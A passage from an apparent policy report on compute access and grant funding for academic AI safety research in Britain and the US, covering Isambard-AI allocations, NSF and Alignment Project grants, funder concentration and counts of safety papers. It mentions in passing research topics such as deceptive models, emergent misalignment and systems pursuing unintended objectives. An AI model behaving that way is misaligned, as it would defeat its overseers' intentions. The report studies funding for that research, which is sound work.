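Gateway has no closing date, while Open Access accepts applications through calls. The call that closed in July 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That would cover 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest.

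*AI open access call* describes an unusual selection method. Applicants each review up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who fails to do so on time is disqualified. Administrators then group the proposals into three tiers by score. Proposals in the top tier get hours first, and a partial lottery helps to decide among those in the middle tier until the hours run out. The earliest start date was just over five weeks after the deadline.

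A university project must be led by someone who is at least a lecturer, so a PhD student can't apply alone. Reviewers also look for previous use of GPUs and evidence that the research can't progress without more of them. These criteria are a reasonable way to avoid waste, but they favour groups that already have good hardware. Gateway partly offsets this, since newcomers can use a small grant to build a record of GPU use.

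### What the first evaluation found

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics of AIRR's construction and early operation, based partly on a survey of users. Salmon (2026) summarises the findings in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of users thought the benefits were worth the time and resources it took to get access, and about two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

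The machines had enough capacity to meet demand during the period the consultants studied, and early figures are consistent with this. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports that almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 GPU hours between January and early June 2025, when only the first 168 GPUs were running. If those GPUs were available throughout, the projects used about a sixth of the possible GPU hours. The average project used about 1,700 hours, far less than the current limits.

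By late 2026 the research clouds had little spare capacity. The evaluation concludes that "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a small reserve to prevent long queues. For some projects, applicants have requested ten times the available computing time. Olson also cites a May 2026 survey in which 87% of users said they couldn't have done their work without the free access.

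These surveys probably overstate the programme's benefits. They covered people who had been granted computing time, not those whose applications failed or who never applied, and users who want the service to continue have a reason to praise it. An innovation that followed a grant might also have happened on rented machines. The rise in use from about a sixth to over nine tenths, on a machine with 32 times as many GPUs, is stronger evidence that researchers value the programme.

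A second government-commissioned report, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimates demand for AI computing across Britain. Salmon gives the estimate as 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031, and says national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. These figures seem inconsistent, because Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million GPU hours a year, about 0.1% of the lower estimate. The 15% may instead be a share of the answers to Technopolis's survey, which over-represents people who already use national facilities. Either way, the figures are a poor basis for deciding how large AIRR should be.

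### How much reaches safety research

There seems to be no published figure for the share of either resource that goes to safety research. This gap is notable for AIRR because safety was one of the reasons for funding it. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, a notice of the evaluation contract, lists "safer AI" among the policy objectives the consultants were to assess. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, part of the grant agreement, includes research on reducing the risks of frontier AI among the machine's purposes but does not reserve any of the machine's time for it.

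The government's own safety researchers have more secure access. When ministers announced the first stage in 2023, they promised priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) explains that Isambard-AI had to support the institute's mission as well as open academic research, so it had to meet stricter rules on access and cybersecurity. By March 2026, the institute was using the machine to study the risks of advanced AI, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants*. The number of hours it uses is not public, but its known work on the machine includes the tampering tests for *Deep Ignorance*.

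University researchers have to compete through the ordinary calls, which have become less open to safety projects. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the call that accompanied Isambard-AI's opening, did not list AI safety among its four priority areas, but two of them, fundamental AI research and AI for national security, could have included it. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), published that November, covered AI-for-science priorities. The 2026 Open Access call listed medical research, materials science, fusion energy, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery.

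A safety researcher could apply under the last of these, because it covers new algorithms and software tools. But the other applicants review each proposal and score it on how well it matches the priorities, so a proposal on deceptive language models might go to people who work on fusion or cancer. Some safety work is accepted. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* mentions a project on how to train AI agents securely and how easily someone can corrupt them.

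Most academic safety groups therefore have a clear path only to Gateway's 10,000 GPU hours. Giving them more would take little from other users. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, about 480,000 GPU hours, would be enough for 48 full Gateway grants or for training 30 models like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What the grants would have paid for

Converting GPU hours into operations shows which of the earlier cases a grant would have covered. Isambard-AI's GPUs belong to the same generation as the H100. At 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, each does

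0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour

The machine's advertised speed of 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second would give a figure almost ten times as high. That speed is a theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the arithmetic that most training uses.

No standard NAIRR award is available for comparison, so the table assumes an award of 10,000 hours on the A100, an older GPU that Delta has. At 40% of its peak speed, an A100 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour, roughly a third as many.

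| Allocation | GPU hours | Operations | Work it would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, assumed award | 10,000 on A100s | 4.5 × 10²¹ | Two pre-training runs of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model |
| AIRR Gateway, maximum | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | One run of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, or ten times the GPU time that CyberGym used |
| AIRR Open Access, minimum | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | The *Deep Ignorance* filter and three of its models |
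| AIRR Open Access, maximum | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | All the *Deep Ignorance* training, about 20 times over |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | About two thirds of a run of 10²⁶ operations |

A Gateway grant of 10,000 GPU hours, spread over three months, is enough to run fewer than five GPUs continuously. The typical academic in the 2024 survey already had four for days at a time. But the grant provides newer GPUs, lasts for months, and lets a group use many GPUs at once. With 100 GPUs, a group could use the whole allocation in about four days. Isambard-AI also has a fast network for running one job across several machines, which many university clusters can't do.

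Even Gateway provides far more computing time than the small experiments require. The Stanford group's DPO dialogue model, a sparse autoencoder for the small Llama and EPFL's largest filtering run would each take under 100 GPU hours, so a group could repeat any of them a hundred times or more.

The size of the grant matters most for pre-training. A Gateway grant covers one run of the larger Pythia model but not the second run needed for a controlled comparison. The smallest Open Access grant covers three *Deep Ignorance* models, enough to compare one unfiltered model with two filtered in different ways. The largest could cover training a model with 100 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, well beyond any university-led case described so far.

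Isambard-AI also offers more memory, with four GPUs and about 864 gigabytes in each of its 1,362 units. The 405-billion-parameter Llama, which needs 810 gigabytes, would just fit on one unit but run slowly, because much of that memory belongs to the ordinary processors rather than the GPUs. Two or three units would hold it comfortably.

The rest of CyberGym and the discovery of emergent misalignment needed API credits and OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which no number of GPU hours could have replaced. Britain built the computers that the governance experts had asked for, but AIRR's grants don't include access to closed models. Such access can also disappear suddenly. Olson notes that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. British researchers could still have used open-weight models on Isambard-AI.

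### Whether public computing closes the gap

Public machines provide much of what academic groups need to fine-tune or inspect open-weight models, or to pre-train models with a few billion parameters. Universities still have far less computing power than the companies that build frontier models. Olson compares Isambard-AI's roughly 5,500 chips with the more than 220,000 that Anthropic can use at a single SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, about 40 times as many. Hundreds of projects also share Isambard-AI, and its largest grant is equivalent to 160 GPUs running continuously for a year.

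The British government has committed a further £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. If the starting point includes all of Isambard-AI, the target equals about 109,000 of its GPUs, half of what Anthropic already has in Tennessee. A twentyfold rise over five years means doubling every 14 months. The computing used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, so AIRR would still fall further behind.

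Counting chips exaggerates the gap between national clouds and companies for safety research, since a company uses most of its chips to serve customers and train products. It would be fairer to compare the clouds with the computing that companies give their safety teams, but companies don't generally publish that figure. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which Isambard-AI could do in about a year and a half. Using it that way would be difficult politically as well as technically, because every other user would have to stop.

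Academic AI safety researchers share Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer with medical researchers, who are using it to work on personalised cancer vaccines and a blood test for early Alzheimer's disease. About a quarter of the time goes to companies. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that start-ups backed by the fund can get up to 1 million GPU hours each, so eight of them could use as much as the whole 2026 Open Access call offers. The government can also pause an academic project to make room for urgent national work. That could help the AI Security Institute test a dangerous new model quickly, but a PhD student in the middle of a training run would have to wait.

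Time on public machines also tends to go to universities that are already strong. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at R1 universities, the American category for the most research-active institutions, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. They used roughly three quarters of the computing time. These figures mostly predate the NAIRR, and we would expect some concentration because R1 universities employ a large share of the country's researchers. On these figures, the average R1 user consumed only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. The imbalance is therefore mainly in who uses the machines at all, and larger grants to researchers elsewhere would do little to correct it.

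Allen and Taufer blame a shortage of time and support staff. Someone has to find the right call for proposals, write the proposal, adapt the code to an unfamiliar machine and report on the results. Large universities have specialists for this, but at smaller ones it falls to lecturers with heavy teaching loads, who do it in the evenings. The support and training planned for the NAIRR's operations centre could help smaller universities more than extra hardware would.

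AIRR grants consist only of computing time, unlike some private safety grants that combine money with cloud credits. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected Isambard-AI to cost over £300 million across five or six years, including electricity and staff. At 90% use, that comes to about £1.20 to £1.40 per GPU hour, so a full Gateway grant is worth roughly £13,000, or $17,000, which is 17 times the usual API grant from OpenAI or Anthropic. But at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for an experienced safety researcher, that sum would pay for only about three weeks of one person's work. A group that already has a funded student can do a great deal with a Gateway grant, but the grant can't be used to hire anyone.

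Philanthropists can pay for computing on the same scale as governments. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has given the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre $334 million for a machine called Garnet, more than three times NSF's budget for all its regional hubs. The centre will run Garnet and expects to open it in mid-2027, with recent Nvidia GPUs, expert support for users and some time reserved for Illinois researchers (NCSA, 2026). Garnet will serve every field from astrophysics to climate science, so safety researchers will face much the same competition there as in Bristol.

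## Grants for university safety research

Professors who get time on a public computer still need money to pay people to use it. University groups pay many of their students and staff from research grants, which professors apply for and which last a few years. Two public schemes have made such grants specifically for AI safety. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme took proposals in 2023 and 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project announced its first winners in February 2026. Both combined government money with private donations, and neither is open to applicants in late 2026.

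### The American programme

NSF ran its programme with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. According to the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds and make about nine awards in each. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme.

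Only American universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations could apply. Each proposal had to define what "safe" meant for its system, list the conditions under which the system would stay safe, and explain how the team would test this. NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at ordinary tasks. Ren and colleagues raised a similar concern a year later when they complained about safetywashing. NSF also ruled out defences against deliberate attacks, so Cohen and colleagues' certified image classifiers would probably not have qualified.

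In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of $991,000 each. Universities led all of them. Most concerned robots, self-driving cars, power grids and other systems that act in the physical world. Only two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with the University of Illinois, clearly focused on models that generate text or other sequences.

The second round included a George Mason University project on testing self-driving car software in near-collisions. The project runs until September 2027, and CPS-VO, a website for researchers in computer-controlled physical systems, lists it among current awards. NSF has since archived the call, so existing projects continue but nobody can apply for new awards. The awards provided only money, so a team that needed GPUs had to budget for them or apply separately for time on a public machine.

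### The British-led scheme

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the first backers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government institute joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million.

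The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Winners can also get cloud computing and API credits, so the scheme can provide both the money and the computing power that a safety group usually has to find elsewhere. DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits was on offer at the launch.

Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average award works out to about £450,000.

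The institute's announcement doesn't give universities' share of the 60 projects, but it describes three winners. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are studying a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Universities host two of these three projects, but three is far too few to estimate their share of all 60.

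Fewer than 8% of applicants to the British programme won money, but most of the rest had spent little time applying. The first form asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Only shortlisted teams wrote a full proposal, with several weeks of help from one of the institute's researchers, and about 60% of those teams won funding. NSF's safety programme asked every applicant for a project description of up to 15 pages. The British design suits a small university better because applicants do most of the work only once they have a good chance of winning.

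The government had promised a second round for summer 2026. The institute now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. Several members of the team that ran the scheme, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left to found a non-profit called Resolution, and their departure may have made a second round harder to run.

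| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | NSF | UK AI Security Institute |
| Total money | $20 million planned | Over £27 million, about $36 million |
| Other funders | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon; Schmidt Sciences and other private funders |
| Award size | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
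| Usual length | Up to three or four years | 6 to 24 months |
| Winners | 11 projects in the first round | 60 projects |
| Led by universities | All 11 | Two of the three that the institute describes |
| Computing | No separate allowance | Cloud and API credits |
| Late 2026 | Closed; at least one project runs to September 2027 | Closed; no second round expected this year |

### What a grant buys

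Most of the money is spent on people. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists salaries, software licences, computing, travel and part of the university's running costs among the expenses a grant can cover. The grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but not for a whole four-year PhD. The institute pays monthly in arrears, so the university must cover the bills first. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

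The example below is for an American professor with two doctoral students and a modest amount of computing. The rates for salary, tuition and overhead (the university's charge for buildings and administration) are round assumptions, and real ones vary widely between universities. The GPU rate is close to the Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024, which works out to $1.86 per GPU hour.

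| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | One month's pay and benefits a year, $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Two students' pay and benefits | $40,000 each a year | $240,000 |
| Two students' tuition | $20,000 each a year | $120,000 |
| Computing | 10,000 GPU hours a year at $2 an hour | $60,000 |
| Travel and publication | $10,000 a year | $30,000 |
| Overhead | 55% of everything except tuition | $214,500 |
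| **Total** | | **$724,500** |

This total fits within NSF's $800,000 limit for smaller projects. Including overhead, the students account for about two thirds of it and computing for 13%. Doubling the GPU hours would add $93,000 and take the project over the limit.

The 30,000 GPU hours are enough to run slightly more than one GPU continuously for three years. They would cover hundreds of experiments like EPFL's on data filtering, but not quite two *Deep Ignorance* models. If the group spent the $60,000 on API credits instead, it could pay for a project like CyberGym.

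Overhead also affects whether a group should rent GPUs or buy them. American universities usually charge it on rented computing but not on expensive equipment, so with 55% overhead, a $2 GPU hour costs the grant $3.10. At that price, the $130,000 that four H100s cost in 2024 would rent about 42,000 GPU hours. Buying is therefore cheaper for a group that would keep its four GPUs busy more than 40% of the time over three years, not counting electricity and repairs. The Alignment Project doesn't let grantees spend its money on equipment that will be useful mainly after the project ends, which makes its computing credits more valuable.

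The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that an Alignment Project award will pay five people to work full time for two years on whether models can detect when they are being tested. If the award is within the usual limit of £1 million, it provides at most £100,000 per person per year to cover all costs.

### Fewer grants and richer departments

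American professors who missed NSF's safety programme now face more competition for the agency's other grants. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, although its total funding held steady.

The cut in the number of grants explains most of the fall in the success rate. With the same number of proposals as before, the rate would have been about 21%. Researchers must also have submitted roughly 9% more proposals to account for the remaining two points, perhaps because more researchers had been turned down and applied again.

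Allen and Taufer read the figures as a sign that money is moving towards fewer, larger projects. The figures would look the same if NSF had started paying more of each multi-year grant in advance, because a year's budget would then cover fewer awards. In that case, some of the money would become available again in later years.

Their evidence about departments fits the first explanation better. Median research spending at 57 American computing departments with PhD programmes rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or nearer 20% after adjusting for inflation of about 25%. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile jumped from $28.5 million to $45.5 million but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

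Spending on computing research also varies by region. NSF has a programme, EPSCoR, for states that have historically won little of its money. The most research-active universities in those states spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million at similar universities elsewhere. NSF has archived a programme that helped new computing faculty outside the leading research universities to get started.

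None of these figures separates AI safety from the rest of computing, and the field may have done better than average because funders are interested in AI. But a safety researcher at a poorer university has lost one dedicated source of money and is now less likely to get money elsewhere. The example team could lose all of one student's funding if one grant were not renewed.

### Dependence on a few philanthropists

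Open Philanthropy supported Cybench, the off-switch game, some of the people who built NDIF, and NSF's programme. It is now called Coefficient Giving (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). FAR.AI, a non-profit safety group, lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters, and Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project. Because so few funders support so many groups, a change of mind at one can affect much of the field at once.

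A funder can also influence which questions researchers ask. NSF guarded against the most direct form of this by barring employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking any part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. Open Philanthropy made its grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, but most of the first round went to work on robots, vehicles and similar systems, which suggests that the philanthropists did not simply get the projects they might have chosen.

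Their influence is easier to see in the call for proposals, which NSF based on goals it shared with the two funders. NSF asked for ways to inspect the internal logic of trained models and warned about systems that competently pursue unintended objectives. Both are common themes in research on advanced AI. The call gave professors a reason to work on problems that ordinary computing grants may neglect, so this kind of influence isn't necessarily harmful. But it gives a few programme officers a lot of power to define safety research.

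Coefficient Giving's largest grant for technical AI safety went to a non-profit rather than a university. In July 2026, it committed $160 million to Resolution, which Irving and others had founded. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The full sum is eight times the planned budget of NSF's programme and would pay for about 220 teams like the one in the example for three years.

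Universities probably could not have used the money that way, because there aren't 220 suitable professors available. Resolution describes a shortage of experienced researchers as a bottleneck. Its hiring could make the shortage worse for universities, because it pays well above academic rates. One of its founders, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post to work on alignment. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for them. Universities would then have to train researchers whom better-funded groups later recruit.

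In response to these concerns, Resolution says it will publish its work openly, pass a small part of the grant on to others and encourage donors to support smaller groups. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, but it intends to raise money from several sources later. It expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock market listing. Such donations would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving but increase its dependence on wealth from the companies whose models it studies.

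### Company money in a public scheme

That concern already applies to the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average-sized awards. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have also contributed. All four companies have a commercial interest in what the public hears about AI safety.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* replies that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can go ahead. The timetable supports this, since full proposals were due in October 2025 and the institute planned to decide in November, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public. The institute also does not let researchers who help applicants sit on the panel that assesses the final proposals.

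However, the scheme's rules leave room for influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. The institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the type of project and the source of its funding. The board that advises on the scheme's research focus includes a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also sits on OpenAI's board, as well as several academics with no such role.

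None of this shows that a company has blocked or altered a project. However, OpenAI's assurance covers only its own contribution, not any terms that other funders may have set. The institute could settle much of the doubt by publishing which funder paid for each award and on what conditions.

A company can also influence a field by funding the work it wants outsiders to do. OpenAI says that companies are best placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent groups are valuable for theory and unconventional ideas. This division of labour is sensible given what universities can afford, but it also suits OpenAI, because theoretical work rarely exposes embarrassing faults in a product. Truthful AI found emergent misalignment by experimenting on OpenAI's model. Similar work can qualify for the Alignment Project, which accepts research on new threats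 if it is relevant to AI safety, but researchers still need a company to give them access to the model.

### Grants and the pace of model releases

Models change a lot between the proposal and the end of most grants. The George Mason team had to submit its proposal by 16 January 2024, seven months before Cybench came out. CPS-VO gives the project's start date as 1 October 2024, eight and a half months after the deadline. By the time the project ends in September 2027, Cybench will have been saturated for a year and a half.

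Newer schemes are much quicker. The table uses the planned timetables from two UK AI Security Institute pages, *How to apply* and *Grants*. *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme launched in March 2025 with awards of £50,000 to £200,000.

| Funding | Time to a decision | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, George Mason award | 8½ months from the deadline to the start of work | 3 years |
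| Alignment Project | 8 to 10 weeks from the first deadline | Usually 6 to 24 months |
| Challenge Fund | Up to about 10 weeks from the application | Varies |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | 6 weeks from the first conversation | Not announced |

A public body can therefore decide almost as fast as a private donor, at least when it has a large team of specialists to read the proposals. A public body also has to go through checks that a donor can skip, and the institute was comparing hundreds of proposals while Coefficient Giving was considering one.

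Researchers need time to hire even when a funder decides quickly. The UK AI Security Institute wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing an agreement, and applicants objected that they could not recruit anyone in that time. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment time in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because of this. Even so, doctoral students typically start in the autumn and stay for four years or more. A professor who takes one on with a one-year grant has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

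Very short deadlines also favor universities with experienced grant writers and existing partners, because those without them may not be able to respond in time. Allen and Taufer cite a $293 million call from the US Department of Energy for AI in science, which opened in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later.

How much delay matters depends on the research. A plan to test a particular model can be out of date before the first payment arrives. Delay matters less for theory, as researchers were still extending the 2016 off-switch game in 2024. Experiments on why training goes wrong are somewhere in between, because a team can usually switch to a newer open-weight model without changing its question. Funders could sensibly let grant holders change models and benchmarks freely, and reserve quick, small grants for urgent tests.

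Short-lived grant programmes may be a bigger obstacle than slow decisions for someone building a university group. NSF's programme accepted proposals twice, less than eight months apart, and the Alignment Project has accepted them once. A student who began a PhD when the NSF programme opened in 2023 could easily still be enrolled today, but there has been no third round for the professor to apply to.

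## Whether comparisons of contributions undercount universities

Anyone deciding how much money or computing power to give university groups would want to know how much AI safety research universities already produce, but nobody has a reliable figure. Some comparisons leave universities out. Others count people, papers, citations or collaborations, and the results depend on which they count. Economic theory gives a reason to expect little from universities, though its assumptions fit them poorly.

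### Why small members of a group might contribute little

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that its provider can't easily keep from anyone. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* how far AI safety fits this description. A published method for training models to refuse dangerous requests fits it well, because any developer can use the method without leaving less for others. But whoever did the research bore the whole cost. Nations, companies and research institutions therefore have a reason to free-ride, or wait for someone else to do the work.

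The likely result is too little research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies may not have enough incentive to prevent harms to other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spread to others, which is the standard argument for public grants.

The best-known answer to the question of who ends up paying comes from a study of military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why large NATO members spent a greater share of their income on defence than small ones. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each protected by any defence the other buys.

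Suppose a unit of defence costs 5. Big Atlantis values the first unit at 16, the second at 14, and each further unit at 2 less. Little Atlantis values every unit half as much. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy six units and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys six, and Little Atlantis would value a seventh at only 2, so it buys nothing. Big Atlantis pays the whole cost and gets two thirds of the benefit. The alliance also ends up with too little defence. A seventh unit would be worth 4 to Big Atlantis and 2 to Little Atlantis, which together is more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone.

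The calculation behind this extreme outcome leaves out the effect of heavy defence spending on what a country has left for everything else. When Olson and Zeckhauser included this effect, the small ally contributed something, but still less than its share.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on 14 NATO countries in 1964. Spearman's correlation between national income and the percentage of it spent on defence was 0.49. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share, 7.7%. They explain that some military spending serves purely national ends, and Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

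In this theory, a "large" member is one that values the good highly, whatever its budget. A company that sells AI can lose customers or face lawsuits when its models misbehave, while a university gains little directly from safer models. If universities gained only safer models from safety research, the theory would predict that they leave most of it to the companies.

But universities resemble Portugal more than Little Atlantis, because their researchers have private reasons to contribute. A student who finds a flaw in a safety method gets a publication, a degree and perhaps a job, whether or not anyone fixes the flaw. Companies have private reasons too, since a more obedient model is easier to sell. They can also keep their results secret, in which case the work is no longer a public good. Companies can even free-ride on outsiders. *Position* (2025) points out that the tools and tests outsiders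 produce help the developers whose models they study.

Research also differs from defence because repeating a result, such as the proof of a theorem, adds little, whereas each additional army strengthens an alliance. One small group can supply a result for everyone, as the Stanford team did with DPO. The theory therefore gives better grounds for expecting too little safety research overall than for expecting universities to do less than their share, and whether they do has to be measured.

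### Tables that leave universities out

Many published comparisons cover only companies. The AI Safety Index scores developers on matters such as how openly they share information about risks. Its summer 2025 results, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), include only companies. That suits an index of how developers behave, but it can't show who produces safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) measures research, but only as a share of each company's publications. It also expresses doubt that this share has much to do with what matters.

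Comparisons between countries count university work but don't report it separately. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a machine learning model to find AI safety articles in a large collection of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of them, European authors to 18% and Chinese authors to 12%. A paper from Stanford and a paper from Google each add one to the American total.

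ETO also ranks individual organisations. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most safety articles, and Carnegie Mellon had the largest number of highly cited ones. This ranking reflects universities' contributions better than a table of states and firms does, but it gives no total for universities and omits unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese.

The ranking is also unstable. In the previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, Google came first among highly cited articles, and the American share of all safety articles was 40%, ten percentage points higher. The two editions share five of their six years, so changes in the data probably explain more of the difference than changes in the research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a later version that covers 2019 to 2024 and has more accurate information about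 where authors work.

Even with perfect data, several parties can claim the same project. Suppose a Stanford group wins a grant from the Alignment Project, which has several funders, and publishes a paper with four Stanford authors and one from OpenAI. A table of countries would list the paper under the United States. The British government can list the project among those it funded. OpenAI can count the paper among its publications and also cite its donation to the Alignment Project. These claims are all true, but adding them up counts one project several times. A table with rows only for states and firms would also leave out Stanford, even though it led the work.

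### Counting people

A 2025 headcount lists 70 technical AI safety organisations, with an estimated total of about 620 full-time staff at the active ones, roughly twice the 2022 figure. Its compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected that the list gave the centre 10 staff when it has about 18. They also pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation or calling themselves safety researchers. The compiler agreed that the method misses people who divide their time between safety and other work on language models. Universities probably have many such people, because a professor can work on several subjects at once.

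About 16 of the entries are university groups. Together they have 131 staff, which is 21% of the active total and more than the 90 listed for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. If every university group was undercounted by the same proportion as CHAI, the universities would have about 236 people, or a third of the corrected total.

One centre's complaint is weak evidence about the other 15, though, and the list has other kinds of errors. It includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. Its figure of 15 for OpenAI also looks low. The headcount very likely misses a lot of academics, but we can't tell from it whether it misses a larger share of academics than of company staff.

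### Counting papers

AI safety papers are easier to find than AI safety researchers. A 2026 census used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classified 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, whose papers had not yet been published.

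The total depends heavily on the sources searched and the definition of safety. The census found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, while ETO found about 45,000 articles in a period only one year longer. ETO searched far more than three conferences and used a much broader definition.

The census also includes a search of the papers' full texts for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 2026 papers, 954 could be retrieved, and 150 of those had a connection to a name on the list. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a connection, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organisations that people usually associate with AI safety.

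The 804 is not the universities' share, because some of the 150 also come from universities. The list of organisations includes Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, and Open Philanthropy, which 120 papers over the whole period acknowledge as a funder. Cybench, for example, would count as connected because Open Philanthropy supported it. The search also missed roughly 10% of the connections to organisations, so the true number for 2026 may be closer to 167 than 150.

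The 804 also include work from companies that aren't on the list. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much. It sorts 44,832 AI preprints (papers posted before formal review) from 2025 by where their authors worked. Academics alone wrote 18,335, company researchers alone wrote 2,594 and mixed teams wrote 7,441. Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify the other 16,462, so they checked 50 of those by hand and found that 62% were academic and 30% mixed.

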